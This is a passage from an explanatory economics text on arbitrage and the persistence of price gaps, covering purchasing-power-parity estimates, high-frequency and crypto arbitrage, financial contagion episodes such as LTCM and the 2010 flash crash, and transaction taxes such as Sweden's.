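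The band, the range of gaps too small to attract traders, may also explain why price gaps seem to take years to close. In Obstfeld and Taylor's simulation, a model without a band gave a half-life twice as long as the true one for gaps large enough to attract traders. When they applied a model with a band to actual prices since 1980, the half-lives of gaps outside the band were months instead of years. The estimated bands were about as wide as common rough estimates of transport costs, and they were wider where exchange rates were more volatile. Price gaps within one country behave similarly. O'Connell and Wei (2002) collected prices of goods such as orange juice and toothpaste in 24 American cities and found that the gaps returned to zero, but not at a constant rate.

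Taylor (2000) warns in *Potential Pitfalls for the Purchasing-Power-Parity Puzzle?* that observing prices too rarely biases estimates of how long price gaps last, and that ignoring the band does too. If a gap has a half-life of one month and a researcher has only yearly averages, each average includes the tail of the previous year's gaps, and the estimated half-life is about three months.

| Prices compared | Method | Half-life |
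|---|---|---|
| National price levels, studies up to 1996 (Rogoff) | One speed, no band | 3 to 5 years |
| National price levels, 1960–2015 (Rabe and Waddle) | Speed allowed to change over time | About 3 years |
| Goods categories, American and Canadian city pairs (Gorodnichenko and Tesar) | Separate estimate for each pair and category | 20 months within the US, 23 within Canada, 34 across the border |
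| Goods categories in Europe (Imbs and colleagues) | Different speeds for different goods | As low as 11 months |
| Prices since 1980 (Obstfeld and Taylor) | Band, counting only the part of the gap outside it | Months |

The rows measure different things, so the last does not contradict the first. A gap inside a wide band can last for years, and a shopper pays the whole gap. Rabe and Waddle also estimate that the half-life fell by 1.5 to 3 years over the five decades they studied, so studies may disagree partly because they cover different years.

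### Mobile phones and fish prices in Kerala

The wedge includes the cost of finding out prices elsewhere, which fell sharply within a few years in Kerala, in southern India. A fisherman at sea had to choose a beach before he knew what buyers there would pay. On January 14, 1997, according to NextBillion's *To Do With the Price of Fish*, 11 fishermen at Badagara beach threw away their catches while 27 buyers at markets within 15 kilometers would have bought them.

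Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, surveyed fishermen and wholesalers as mobile phone service spread along the coast between 1997 and 2001. Because coverage arrived in stages, he could compare places that had phones with places still without them. Once fishermen could call several markets from their boats, price differences between markets fell sharply and the law of one price nearly held. Waste disappeared, and both buyers and sellers gained.

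These fishermen already had the fish and a boat, and needed only to know the price. They did not have to be specialist traders, borrow money or wait for prices to converge. Other researchers have since disputed Jensen's statistics and his account of how phones affected the market, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Easy access to price information has done less to even out the prices of retail goods. *Pass-through with Price Dispersion* (2026) notes that online prices for the same product still vary even though searching takes little effort, and that neighboring gas stations often charge different prices. Kerala's wholesalers would buy from any boat that landed, but a shopper who finds a lower price online usually buys one unit and has none to resell to other customers. Shops can therefore keep charging more to people who do not compare prices.

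### Tariffs in 2025

The American tariffs of 2025 raised the wedge on many goods at once. Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez (2025), in *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs*, followed daily prices at major American retailers. The data cover five retailers and about 350,000 goods with a known country of origin, according to the Pricing Lab's *Tariff Tracker*. Prices started to rise in early March 2025 and kept rising gradually. By September, tariffs had added about 0.7 percentage points to the US consumer price index.

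Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez estimate a retail pass-through of 20 percent, so a 10 percent tariff raised shelf prices by about 2 percent. Part of the shortfall arises because a tariff applies to the value of a good at the border. If that value is 40 percent of the shelf price, a 10 percent tariff passed on in full adds only 4 percent. American shops and importers could have absorbed the rest through lower profits, or foreign suppliers could have cut their prices, but American shop prices alone are not enough to tell which.

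Imported goods rose in price about twice as much as domestic goods, which also became more expensive although they bore no tariff directly. According to Pricing Lab, American firms at first absorbed most of the tariffs during the trade war of 2018 and 2019, and retail prices rose later and by less.

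## Millisecond records of automated arbitrage

Shoppers rarely trade on price gaps, but software on electronic exchanges does so within thousandths of a second. The exchanges time-stamp every order, so researchers can measure how long a gap lasted and sometimes identify who competed to close it.

### A shorter gap with the same prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded on American stock exchanges, both of which track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The two prices move together closely over longer periods, but their correlation breaks down completely at intervals of a millisecond, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. When the futures price rises, a fast trader can sell the futures and buy the fund before the fund's price changes.

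The median gap shortened from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per gap stayed the same. Budish and colleagues estimate that this one trade is worth about $75 million a year.

Suppose someone is offering fund shares at $120.01 when a jump in the futures price makes them worth $120.05. The first buyer gains 4 cents a share whether the order takes 97 milliseconds or 7, which is why faster trading did not reduce the profit. In the compute credit example, rivals narrowed the price gap because each extra credit they moved changed the prices. Here the number of shares on offer at the old price is fixed, and the first order to arrive gets them. A new rival can win only by being faster, so trading firms spend money on microwave links, undersea cables and computers next to the exchange.

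Budish and colleagues call this latency arbitrage, meaning profit from public information that many traders see at the same time. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so somebody wins even if all the traders are equally fast. If one of six equally fast firms posted the outdated offer, it tries to cancel while the other five try to buy, and its cancellation arrives first only one time in six. To recover its losses, it widens the spread between its buying and selling prices, which raises other traders' costs.

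### Races in London shares

Ordinary exchange data leave out orders that arrived too late, so they do not show these races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the full record of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts. Aquilina and O'Neill worked at the UK's financial regulator, which has legal powers to request such data. The sample contains 2.2 billion messages and covers the 350 largest UK companies over 43 trading days in the fall of 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

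Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the winning message reached the exchange after the losing one but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

The average race was worth about £2, a little more than half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). At 537 races a day, that is roughly £1,100 a day for each stock. Aquilina and colleagues compared the race price with the market price one second later and found that about a fifth of races lost money, so even this trade carries some risk.

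Races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Six firms won 82 percent of the races and accounted for 87 percent of race losses, since they entered most races. They bought or sold against other traders' quotes in about 80 percent of race trading but supplied only 42 percent of those quotes. As a result, much of the money went from other traders to the six.

Race profits equaled 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races. Traders paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points, so on a £10,000 order, races cost about 53 pence out of a little more than £3. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ending latency arbitrage would make trading 17 percent cheaper. Their worldwide estimate of $5 billion a year is less certain, because it extends nine weeks of data from one exchange to every stock market.

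The London records show prices that stay very closely tied, with gaps of only half a tick lasting a few microseconds. Traders whose quotes are out of date bear the cost.

### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then execute them together at the single price where supply meets demand. Chicago Booth notes that most exchanges already open the trading day with such an auction.

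In the fund example, several firms would see the futures price jump and send orders into the same batch. A bid of $120.02 would lose to a bid of $120.03, and competition would push the price close to $120.05. Most of the 4 cents would go to the seller instead of the fastest buyer. The seller would also usually have time to cancel. A firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before the deadline, one ten-thousandth of the interval. The gap could last longer than the 7 milliseconds of 2011 and still cost investors less.

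In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues also argue that batches would attract more orders and make markets less prone to sudden crashes like the one that hit US shares in May 2010, but smaller and briefer.

In 2016 Bill Harts, who led a lobby group for high-frequency traders, called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". The London records show that it is common, though a defender of current exchanges can point out that half a basis point is small. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading has made markets cheaper overall, although most of the fall in costs came before the mid-2000s. The 17 percent saving was calculated, not measured in a trial, and Budish helped write both the proposal and the study that estimated its benefit.

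A more practical objection is that an exchange might not gain by switching to auctions on its own. US shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. If one exchange ran auctions every tenth of a second while the others traded continuously, a trader who needed to buy at once would use another venue. Exchanges also sell fast connections and data feeds, which would be worth less if speed mattered less. Regulators have ruled on several proposals for "speed bumps", which briefly delay some orders, but they have not broadly agreed on whether to intervene.

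### Waiting for the blockchain

The fund trader can buy and sell almost simultaneously. A trader who sends bitcoin from one exchange to another, as in the Korean trade, has to wait for the blockchain and may face a lower price when the coins arrive. Hautsch, Scheuch and Voigt (2020), in *Building Trust Takes Time*, calculate how large a gap must be before a trader will accept that risk. If the price moves randomly with no trend, the smallest worthwhile gap is

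d = ½σ √(γE + √(γ²E² + 2γ(γ + 1)(γ + 2)(V + E²))),

where σ is the volatility of the price on the selling exchange, E is the expected delay, V is the variance of the delay and γ measures the trader's dislike of risk. Trading fees come on top. The table applies the formula, starting from volatility of 0.09 percent a minute, the average that Hautsch and colleagues measured.

| Expected delay | Standard deviation of delay | Volatility per minute | γ | Smallest worthwhile gap |
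|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0 | 0.09% | 2 | 0.75% |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.09% | 2 | 0.85% |
| 120 minutes | 120 minutes | 0.09% | 2 | 1.71% |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.18% | 2 | 1.71% |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.09% | 4 | 1.26% |
| 10 milliseconds | 0 | 0.09% | 2 | 0.002% |

The bound is proportional to volatility and to the square root of the delay, so quadrupling the delay doubles it. At a delay of 10 milliseconds, it is close to zero.

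Hautsch and colleagues estimated the bound every minute for 16 exchanges from January 2018 to October 2019. The median transfer entered the blockchain in about 9 minutes, but the average was 41 minutes because some took very long. Most exchanges also waited for further blocks before crediting the coins, to guard against fraud. The average bound was 1.21 percent. It would have been 1.01 percent if every exchange had required a single block and 1.75 percent if each had required ten.

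About 84 percent of the price gaps were inside the bound, rising to 91 percent after accounting for trading costs. Hautsch and colleagues describe this as explaining 91 percent of the gaps. That overstates the result, because a wide enough bound would contain almost any gap, and the average gap after trading costs was only 0.33 percent. A harder test is whether gaps widen when the bound does. In their hourly data, a bound 1 basis point higher was associated with a gap about 0.3 basis points wider, and the regression accounted for only 16 percent of the variation.

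The size of the bound also depends heavily on how the formula treats risk. A γ of 2 is a common estimate of people's aversion to risk in their total wealth, but the formula applies it to the profit on one trade, as if the trader had no other wealth. Hautsch and colleagues define utility over total wealth, which makes the smallest worthwhile gap approximately γσ²E/2. In the table's first row, that is about 0.002 percent instead of 0.75 percent. The data are therefore stronger evidence that delay and volatility widen gaps than that delay accounts for most of their size.

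### Keeping money on both sides

A trader who already owns bitcoin on the expensive exchange can sell there immediately, buy on the cheap exchange and move coins between the two later. Saggese, Belmonte and colleagues (2021), in *Who are the arbitrageurs?*, argue that arbitrageurs have to work this way because transfers are too slow. But traders can lose the coins they keep on an exchange if it fails or is hacked. Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2021), in *Fragmentation, Price Formation, and Cross-Impact in Bitcoin Markets*, add that a gain on one exchange does not count as collateral on another, a situation Gromb and Vayanos modeled with separate accounts.

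The evidence suggests that such stocks of coins reduce the effect of delay but do not remove it. Hautsch and colleagues found that the link between the bound and the gap was less than half as strong on exchanges that let customers sell borrowed bitcoin, and about half as strong on exchanges that accepted business customers, who are more likely to hold coins in several places. Coins also moved toward higher prices, with about $240,000 more in bitcoin arriving at an exchange per hour for each extra percentage point in the gap. In the version of the study published in 2024, they report smaller gaps between exchanges that hold more customer money, which they interpret as a sign of trust.

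For traders with money in both markets, fees account for much of the price gap that can persist without being worth trading on. Albers and colleagues used data from 14 large bitcoin markets to predict price changes over the next half second, and their models explained 10 to 37 percent of the variation. But trading on the predictions with immediate orders earned very little on markets that charged high fees for such orders.

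Few people make money from arbitrage even when no coins have to move. Leaked records from Mt. Gox, the largest bitcoin exchange until it collapsed in early 2014, show who made each trade. Customers could buy a bitcoin for $100, sell it there for €80 and, if a euro was worth $1.30, end up with the equivalent of $104. Saggese and colleagues found only 440 users who made such trades. A small, skilled group made most of them and earned a profit on average, while the others lost money after fees. The skilled traders responded faster to changes in the official exchange rate and more often waited for others to accept their prices. This evidence comes from one early exchange, but it fits Shleifer and Vishny's view that arbitrage is the work of a few specialists.

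### Bots that bid for priority

On a decentralized exchange, a program on a blockchain holds a pool of two tokens and sets the price based on the amount of each. A single transaction can buy a token from one pool and sell it to another, and cancel the purchase if the sale fails. This removes the price risk in Hautsch and colleagues' formula, but traders still compete to have their transactions executed first.

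*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) recorded this contest on Ethereum, where transactions that paid higher fees usually went first. Bots that spotted the same gap repeatedly raised their fees to outbid one another. If either of two bots could make $100 from a gap, each has reason to bid almost $100, and most of the profit then goes to whoever orders the transactions. Besides buying faster equipment, as London traders do, these bots could pay for an earlier place in line.

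A trade between a decentralized exchange and an ordinary one cannot use a single transaction, because the ordinary exchange keeps its own books, so traders again need money on both sides. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) identified about 7.2 million such trades on Ethereum between August 2023 and March 2025. They estimate that 19 large traders took in $233.8 million, or about $32 per trade, and that three of them captured three-quarters of it. They could see only the Ethereum half of each trade, so they had to estimate the price on the other side.

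### Prediction markets and gaps that speed cannot close

In a prediction market, a "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and a "no" contract pays $1 if it does not. On Polymarket, a large blockchain-based platform, anyone who holds both can immediately exchange the pair for $1, so a trader who buys the pair for 97 cents can complete a conversion trade in seconds. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders on Polymarket made about $40 million from such trades and from trades across contracts whose outcomes depend on one another.

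The same 3 cents are harder to earn between two platforms. If "yes" costs 55 cents on one platform and "no" costs 42 cents on the other, the trader has to hold both until the event is decided. A 3 percent gain over three months is still a decent return. But the platforms may word their rules differently, and if there is a 3 percent chance that both contracts pay nothing, the expected profit is zero. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) compared four exchanges in the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign and found that identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges. Arbitrage opportunities peaked in the final two weeks, when traders had the shortest wait for a payout.

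Restrictions on who could trade probably contributed to these gaps. Polymarket did not accept American customers during the campaign, while Kalshi, one of the other exchanges, served Americans, so few people could legally trade on both, however fast their software was.

The same limit appears in markets where automated trading is routine. Software could track the Korean bitcoin premium every second, but it could not get won out of the country. Hautsch and colleagues studied 16 exchanges and found that some quoted prices that stayed out of line with nearly all the others, even after allowing for fees and delay. They suggest that the risk of losing money on a particular exchange and local restrictions on customers explain part of this. American exchanges, for example, typically did not let Europeans open accounts.

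## Crises that spread through shared arbitrageurs

Arbitrageurs who trade in several markets fund all their positions with the same money. A loss in one market can therefore make them sell in another, even if the two markets have no goods in common.

### A loss in one market and a sale in another

Suppose a hedge fund, a private investment fund that often trades with borrowed money, has $10 million of its own. It holds a $40 million convergence trade in twin shares and another of the same size in bonds. Its broker requires it to put up 10 percent of each trade, or $8 million in total. If the fund loses $4 million on the bonds, its remaining $6 million supports only $60 million of trades. The broker makes a margin call, and the fund has to close $20 million of its trades. If it cuts both equally, it closes $10 million of the share trade, although nothing has happened to either company.

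As with the compute credits, a forced sale widens the price gap. Suppose every $10 million of trades the fund closes widens the gap by 1 percentage point, in both shares and bonds. The fund then loses money on its remaining trades and has to close more of them. Volatile prices may also lead the broker to raise its margin requirement from 10 percent to 12 percent.

| What the fund has to cover | Closed in each trade | Widening of the share gap |
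|---|---|---|
| The bond loss alone | $10.0 million | 1.0 point |
| The bond loss and the losses its own sales cause | $14.8 million | 1.5 points |
| Both, with the margin at 12 percent | $20.0 million | 2.0 points |

Other funds with the same share trade now lose money too, and some may get margin calls. Binance's customers similarly had to close positions in October 2025, when USDe fell on that one exchange.

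A loss can spread between markets without a broker's involvement. *Contagion as a Wealth Effect* (Kyle and Xiong, 2001) models noise traders who trade at random in one of two markets and convergence traders who trade in both. The convergence traders have logarithmic utility, so the fraction of their wealth they put into a trade depends on its expected return and risk but not on how rich they are. If they lose a tenth of their wealth and nothing else changes, they cut both positions by a tenth. These cuts make returns in the two markets more volatile and more correlated.

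A wider price gap also makes the trade more attractive, which encourages arbitrageurs to add to their positions. Xiong (2001), in *Convergence Trading with Wealth Effects*, finds that convergence traders generally stabilize prices, but after a large enough loss they sell alongside the noise traders and amplify the shock.

### Lenders who change their terms

*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) lets lenders raise the margin, which many earlier models kept fixed. In October 1987, for example, the Chicago exchange raised the margin on an S&P 500 futures contract from $5,000 to $15,000. A lender who cannot tell whether a price fell because of news or a lack of buyers expects more volatility and raises the margin. A lender who knew that the fall was temporary would have reason to lower it, because the likely rebound protects against further losses.

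Traders short of capital put it where it earns the most per dollar of margin. In equilibrium, every asset they trade therefore satisfies

distance between price and value = margin × scarcity of capital,

where scarcity is what an extra dollar of capital would earn. If that is 5 cents, an asset with a margin of 10 percent trades 0.5 percent away from its value, and one with a margin of 40 percent trades 2 percent away. If scarcity doubles, the distances become 1 and 4 percent. A single funding shock moves every price at once, most of all where margins are high. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also show that a small further loss can make the market jump abruptly from a state with low margins and many willing traders to one with high margins and few.

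### A link without a common good

The band model doesn't explain why a bond in one country would affect an oil company's shares in another, since nobody can exchange one for the other. The two can still be linked through a trader with positions in both markets. When that trader runs short of money, the assets it owns in the second market fall in price and those it has sold short rise. This differs from the link created by moving goods between two markets, where extra demand in one raises the price in both.

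The link also has almost no effect while traders have capital to spare, so a long calm record may contain no trace of it.

In *Financially Constrained Arbitrage and Cross-Market Contagion*, Gromb and Vayanos find that letting arbitrageurs into more markets makes their wealth steadier but causes previously unrelated assets to become correlated. According to their slides, a shock to arbitrageurs' wealth has a stronger effect on trades that take longer to converge.

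### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) held convergence trades in bonds, interest-rate contracts and shares around the world. It began 1998 with about $4.7 billion of its own money and more than $120 billion in assets. On August 17 Russia defaulted on its domestic debt, and investors everywhere rushed into safe, easily sold assets. LTCM had bet that certain price gaps would close, but many of them widened at once. By late September it had lost more than $4 billion, and 14 banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion to take it over.

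Roger Lowenstein's history of the fund, *When Genius Failed* (2000), reports that LTCM took a $2.3 billion position in the summer of 1997, half in Shell shares it bought and half in Royal Dutch shares it sold short. Royal Dutch was then 8 to 10 percent too expensive relative to Shell. When LTCM had to close the trade, the premium was about 22 percent, as high as it ever got in de Jong and colleagues' daily data for 1980 to 2002. That change implies a loss of roughly $125 million to $150 million, a small part of LTCM's total losses. LTCM could have kept the trade open if its other trades had not lost so much.

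Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that losses from the Russian default were tiny compared with the value of American stocks and bonds, yet they shook markets worldwide. Traders who operate in several markets with borrowed money can explain how such small losses spread so far. The rise in Royal Dutch's premium over Shell has a less certain cause. LTCM may have caused it by selling its positions, or rivals may have guessed those positions and sold first. Royal Dutch also tended to gain on Shell when New York rose relative to London, so part of the increase may have been unrelated to LTCM.

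### Quantitative funds in August 2007

Nine years later, a similar group of losses hit funds that used computer models to buy some shares and sell short an equal amount of others, which should have protected them from general market moves. On Tuesday and Wednesday, August 7 and 8, these funds lost heavily although share and bond markets moved little. The losses continued on Thursday, when the S&P 500 fell almost 3 percent. Prices rebounded on Friday, but many funds had already cut their positions and missed part of the recovery. Press reports put losses for the month to that point at 5 to 30 percent for some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds.

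Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in amounts proportional to the difference. If the average share rose 1 percent, the strategy shorts twice as much of a share that rose 3 percent as of one that rose 2 percent. The simulated strategy also did badly that week.

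Khandani and Lo suggest that a multi-strategy fund or bank trading desk lost money on credit, perhaps on assets linked to American subprime mortgages, and quickly sold its share portfolio to raise cash. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and those funds then cut their own positions.

The rebound is the best evidence for this account, because there is no reason for prices to recover within days if they fell on bad news about companies. A comparison with August 1998 also supports it. The crisis then was in bonds, and the same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress. In the years between, far more money went into such share strategies, returns shrank, funds borrowed more to make up for it, and hedge funds and banks did more credit trading. These changes gave credit losses more ways to spread to shares.

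Still, nobody has publicly identified the first seller, and Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative. In a later paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) revise their dates, placing a brief first wave of selling on August 1, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on August 6, a day before the losses they had first described. They also report that traders who normally stood ready to buy and sell withdrew money starting on August 8.

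### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The fall began in the E-mini futures contract in Chicago and SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500. Budish and colleagues used the same pair of assets to study fast arbitrage.

The staffs of the two US market regulators gave the first detailed account of the flash crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to the summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many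 contracts.

Cross-market arbitrageurs bought futures and sold SPY or the individual shares. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the futures and SPY each fell about 3 percent. On this reading, arbitrage kept the prices together and so spread the fall from futures to shares.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that a breakdown in arbitrage made the crash worse. Menkveld's blog post on the research, *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (2017), explains that arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller to buyers in other markets by buying from the seller and reselling elsewhere. Without them, the seller reaches only local buyers. Seconds before the crash, prices for the same share on different exchanges drifted unusually far apart. The stocks whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash, according to Yueshen in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. At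 the widest gap, a trader could buy futures for more than 1 percent less than the selling price of SPY, a difference of about 40 times the smallest step in the futures price. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the breakdown cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4 to 5.6 percent of the whole sale.

The two readings are compatible. Suppose a wave of selling would lower the futures price by 8 percent on its own, and the share market is equally deep. If arbitrage works, both prices fall 4 percent. If it stops, futures fall 8 percent and shares stay where they were. Arbitrage therefore hurts holders of shares and protects the seller of futures, and it can work for a while and then partly break down. The remaining dispute is over timing. Arbitrage firms told the regulators that they were still buying futures and selling shares as prices collapsed, while Menkveld and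 Yueshen find that gaps opened before the steepest fall. Some firms may have kept trading with too little money to close the gaps. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

A second crisis, in shares, started at about 2:45, as the futures were about to recover. Many firms that quote prices for thousands of stocks had programmed their systems to pause after large price moves. When prices fell everywhere together, the people in charge suspected faulty data or a disaster they had not heard of, and some stayed out of the market. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 a minute later. Here, too, the shares had only their traders in common, but preset limits triggered the withdrawal instead of margin calls.

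Several rival explanations for the crash remain. US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of misleading the market with large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, because such orders, placed far from the current price, had almost no effect on later prices. They also found that reports of SPY trades were increasingly delayed as the crash began, and that prices started to recover once the delay passed 90 seconds and the reports carried a warning label. A five-second halt in futures trading happened at almost the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the record which of the two mattered.

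In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found from individual account records that high-frequency traders in the futures market did not change their behavior during the crash. But these traders and the market's other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell.

### Exchange-traded funds

Arbitrage also ties the price of an exchange-traded fund (ETF) like SPY to the prices of the shares it owns on ordinary days. If a rush of buyers pushes the fund's price above the value of those shares, arbitrageurs sell the fund and buy the shares, whose prices rise without any news about the companies. In *Do ETFs Increase Volatility?*, Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi (2018) tested whether this makes the shares more volatile, or whether ETFs absorb trading that would otherwise take place in the shares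 themselves.

Shares that ETFs own more of are more volatile, but that could be because ETFs favor volatile shares. To test whether ETF ownership itself raises volatility, Ben-David and colleagues used the rule that assigns companies to the Russell stock indexes. Once a year, the Russell 1000 takes roughly the 1,000 largest American companies and the Russell 2000 takes the next 2,000. A company that slips just below the cutoff goes from being one of the smallest in the first index to one of the largest in the second, so ETFs that copy the indexes end up owning more of it, although the company has barely changed.

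After such a switch, the change in ETF ownership raised a typical share's volatility from the median to about the 65th percentile. Most of the price effect of money flowing into or out of ETFs disappeared within 40 days, which suggests that the flows put temporary pressure on prices rather than helping them reflect news faster. In an earlier version, Ben-David and colleagues found stronger effects in shares that were cheap to trade and borrow, as one would expect if arbitrage transmitted the pressure. The volatility estimate applies to companies near the cutoff, and Ben-David and colleagues warn against assuming that the effect is as large for all shares.

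### Separating shared traders from shared shocks

The Russell study compares similar companies with different exposure to arbitrage. Case studies of crises have no such comparison, and they leave out losses that did not spread. In September 2006 the hedge fund Amaranth lost about $6 billion on natural gas, more than LTCM had lost, and other markets hardly moved.

Rising correlations in a crisis are also weak evidence of a new link. Suppose returns in a second market equal β times returns in the first plus independent noise. Their correlation is

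βσ₁ / √(β²σ₁² + σ₂²),

where σ₁ is the volatility of the first market and σ₂ that of the noise. With β = 0.5 and both volatilities equal to 1, the correlation is 0.45. If the first market becomes three times as volatile, it rises to 0.83, although the link between the markets is exactly as strong as before. Kristin Forbes and Roberto Rigobon made this point in 2002 and found that it explained much of the apparent contagion in earlier crises.

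A real link between markets can exist even when traders are not short of money. In Kodres and Pritsker's *A Rational Expectations Model of Financial Contagion* (2001), investors respond to a shock in one country by adjusting their holdings in others to control their exposure to risks the countries share.

Researchers can separate these explanations better when they know who trades what. On the New York Stock Exchange, each stock used to have one specialist firm that made its market. Coughenour and Saad (2004), cited by Brunnermeier and Pedersen, found that ease of trading rose and fell together more among stocks with the same specialist than among other stocks, and more so when the specialist had less capital. The pattern weakened after specialists merged. A general panic would not explain why the pattern depended on the specialist, but the exchange did not assign stocks to firms at random,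 so stocks with the same specialist may have been alike in other ways.

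## Policy changes that put a tax or a limit on crossing

Governments sometimes deliberately weaken the link between prices in different markets by taxing or limiting trade across a border. In 1978 the economist James Tobin proposed a small tax on every currency exchange, so that governments could set interest rates to suit their own economies. With a 1 percent tax, moving money abroad and back costs 2 percent. To make up for that, a three-month investment abroad would need an interest rate about 8 percentage points a year higher than at home, while a ten-year investment would need one only 0.2 points higher.

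Others have made a similar case for taxing share trades. Barr and Sellin, in *Throwing sand in the gears*, explain that traders who buy shares when they are cheap relative to their value steady prices, while those who buy because prices are rising destabilize them. A tax helps if it mainly drives out the second group. Habermeier and Kirilenko, in *Securities Transaction Taxes and Financial Markets*, object that such taxes can make prices less informative and more volatile.

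### Levies and caps in the credit example

A sandbox platform could charge for each trade, charge for each credit that enters from outside, or cap the number of credits that enter. The table compares entry charges with an entry cap, assuming many competing traders, a base wedge of $0.50 and an outside market four times as deep as the sandbox. As before, the shock raises the sandbox's no-trade price from $10 to $11.

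| Policy | Credits moved per day | Sandbox and outside price | Credits moved after the shock | Prices after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | $8.80 and $8.30 | 50,000 | $9.00 and $8.50 |
| $1 levy | 10,000 | $9.60 and $8.10 | 30,000 | $9.80 and $8.30 |
| $2 levy | 0 | $10.00 and $8.00 | 10,000 | $10.60 and $8.10 |
| Cap of 10,000 credits | 10,000 | $9.60 and $8.10 | 10,000 | $10.60 and $8.10 |

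The $1 levy cuts trade by two-thirds, but the shock still raises the outside price by $0.20, the same amount as without the levy, because the gap between the two prices stays at the edge of the band. The $2 levy restores the $2.50 wedge, so only the second half of the shock affects the outside market.

The cap initially produces the same prices as the $1 levy but, like a position limit, passes none of the shock from one market to the other. The platform collects $10,000 a day from the levy, whereas under the cap the traders allowed to cross keep that amount as profit.

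A trader who brings a credit into the sandbox and sells it once pays the same under a levy on each sandbox trade as under a levy on entry. But agents who trade with one another also pay the levy on each trade, so a $1 charge adds $5 to the cost of a credit that changes hands five times. A levy on entry doesn't tax those trades, but it also doesn't tax convergence trades, in which nothing crosses. A tax can sharply reduce trade without loosening the link between prices, so the large falls in volume reported in studies of real taxes are weak evidence about that link.

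### Sweden's tax on brokers

In January 1984 Sweden began taxing both the buyer and the seller of shares at 0.5 percent, and in July 1986 it doubled the rates (Campbell and Froot 1994, *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*). Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, found that prices and trading fell after the tax began, but volatility did not. After the 1986 increase, much of the trading moved to London. Coelho (2014), in *Dodging Robin Hood*, cites Umlauf's figure of a 60 percent fall in trading on the Stockholm exchange.

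The tax applied to the services of Swedish brokers, so foreigners could avoid it by using brokers elsewhere. Campbell and Froot report that large US institutions paid an average tax of 1.36 percent to buy and sell Swedish shares in 1987, when the official rate was 2 percent. By 1990 they paid 0.26 percent, although the official rate had not changed. Avoiding the tax was harder for Swedish investors, because the government charged them 6 percent on money they moved offshore, three times the tax on a purchase and sale.

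In 1988 only 27 percent of trading in Ericsson, the most actively traded Swedish company, took place in Stockholm. Comparable figures start in that year, so they can't be used to measure how much trading Sweden's tax on share trading had already driven away. After Sweden abolished the tax in December 1991, Stockholm's average proportion of trading rose from 40 to 50 percent for shares that foreigners could own, but only from 52 to 56 percent for all shares. London may have kept business it had won because of the tax, or it may have attracted that business anyway, since Sweden also lifted its capital controls during those years.

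The bond market reacted more strongly to a much lower tax. From January 1989 each side of a bond trade paid at most 0.015 percent. In the first week, bond trading was about 85 percent below its average for the summer of 1987, and trading in futures on bonds and bills was about 98 percent below, though part of that drop came before the tax took effect. Bond investors avoided the tax without having to go to London, by switching to untaxed Swedish securities and to private forward contracts that paid almost the same as the taxed futures. The government had expected the tax to raise 1.5 billion kronor a year, but it collected about 50 million. It repealed the tax on bonds in April 1990, and trading recovered.

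### Britain's charge for leaving the register

Britain taxes the legal transfer of ownership of British shares, and investors cannot avoid the tax by using a foreign broker. The rate was 0.5 percent from 1986, and Campbell and Froot found that US institutions paid close to the full amount.

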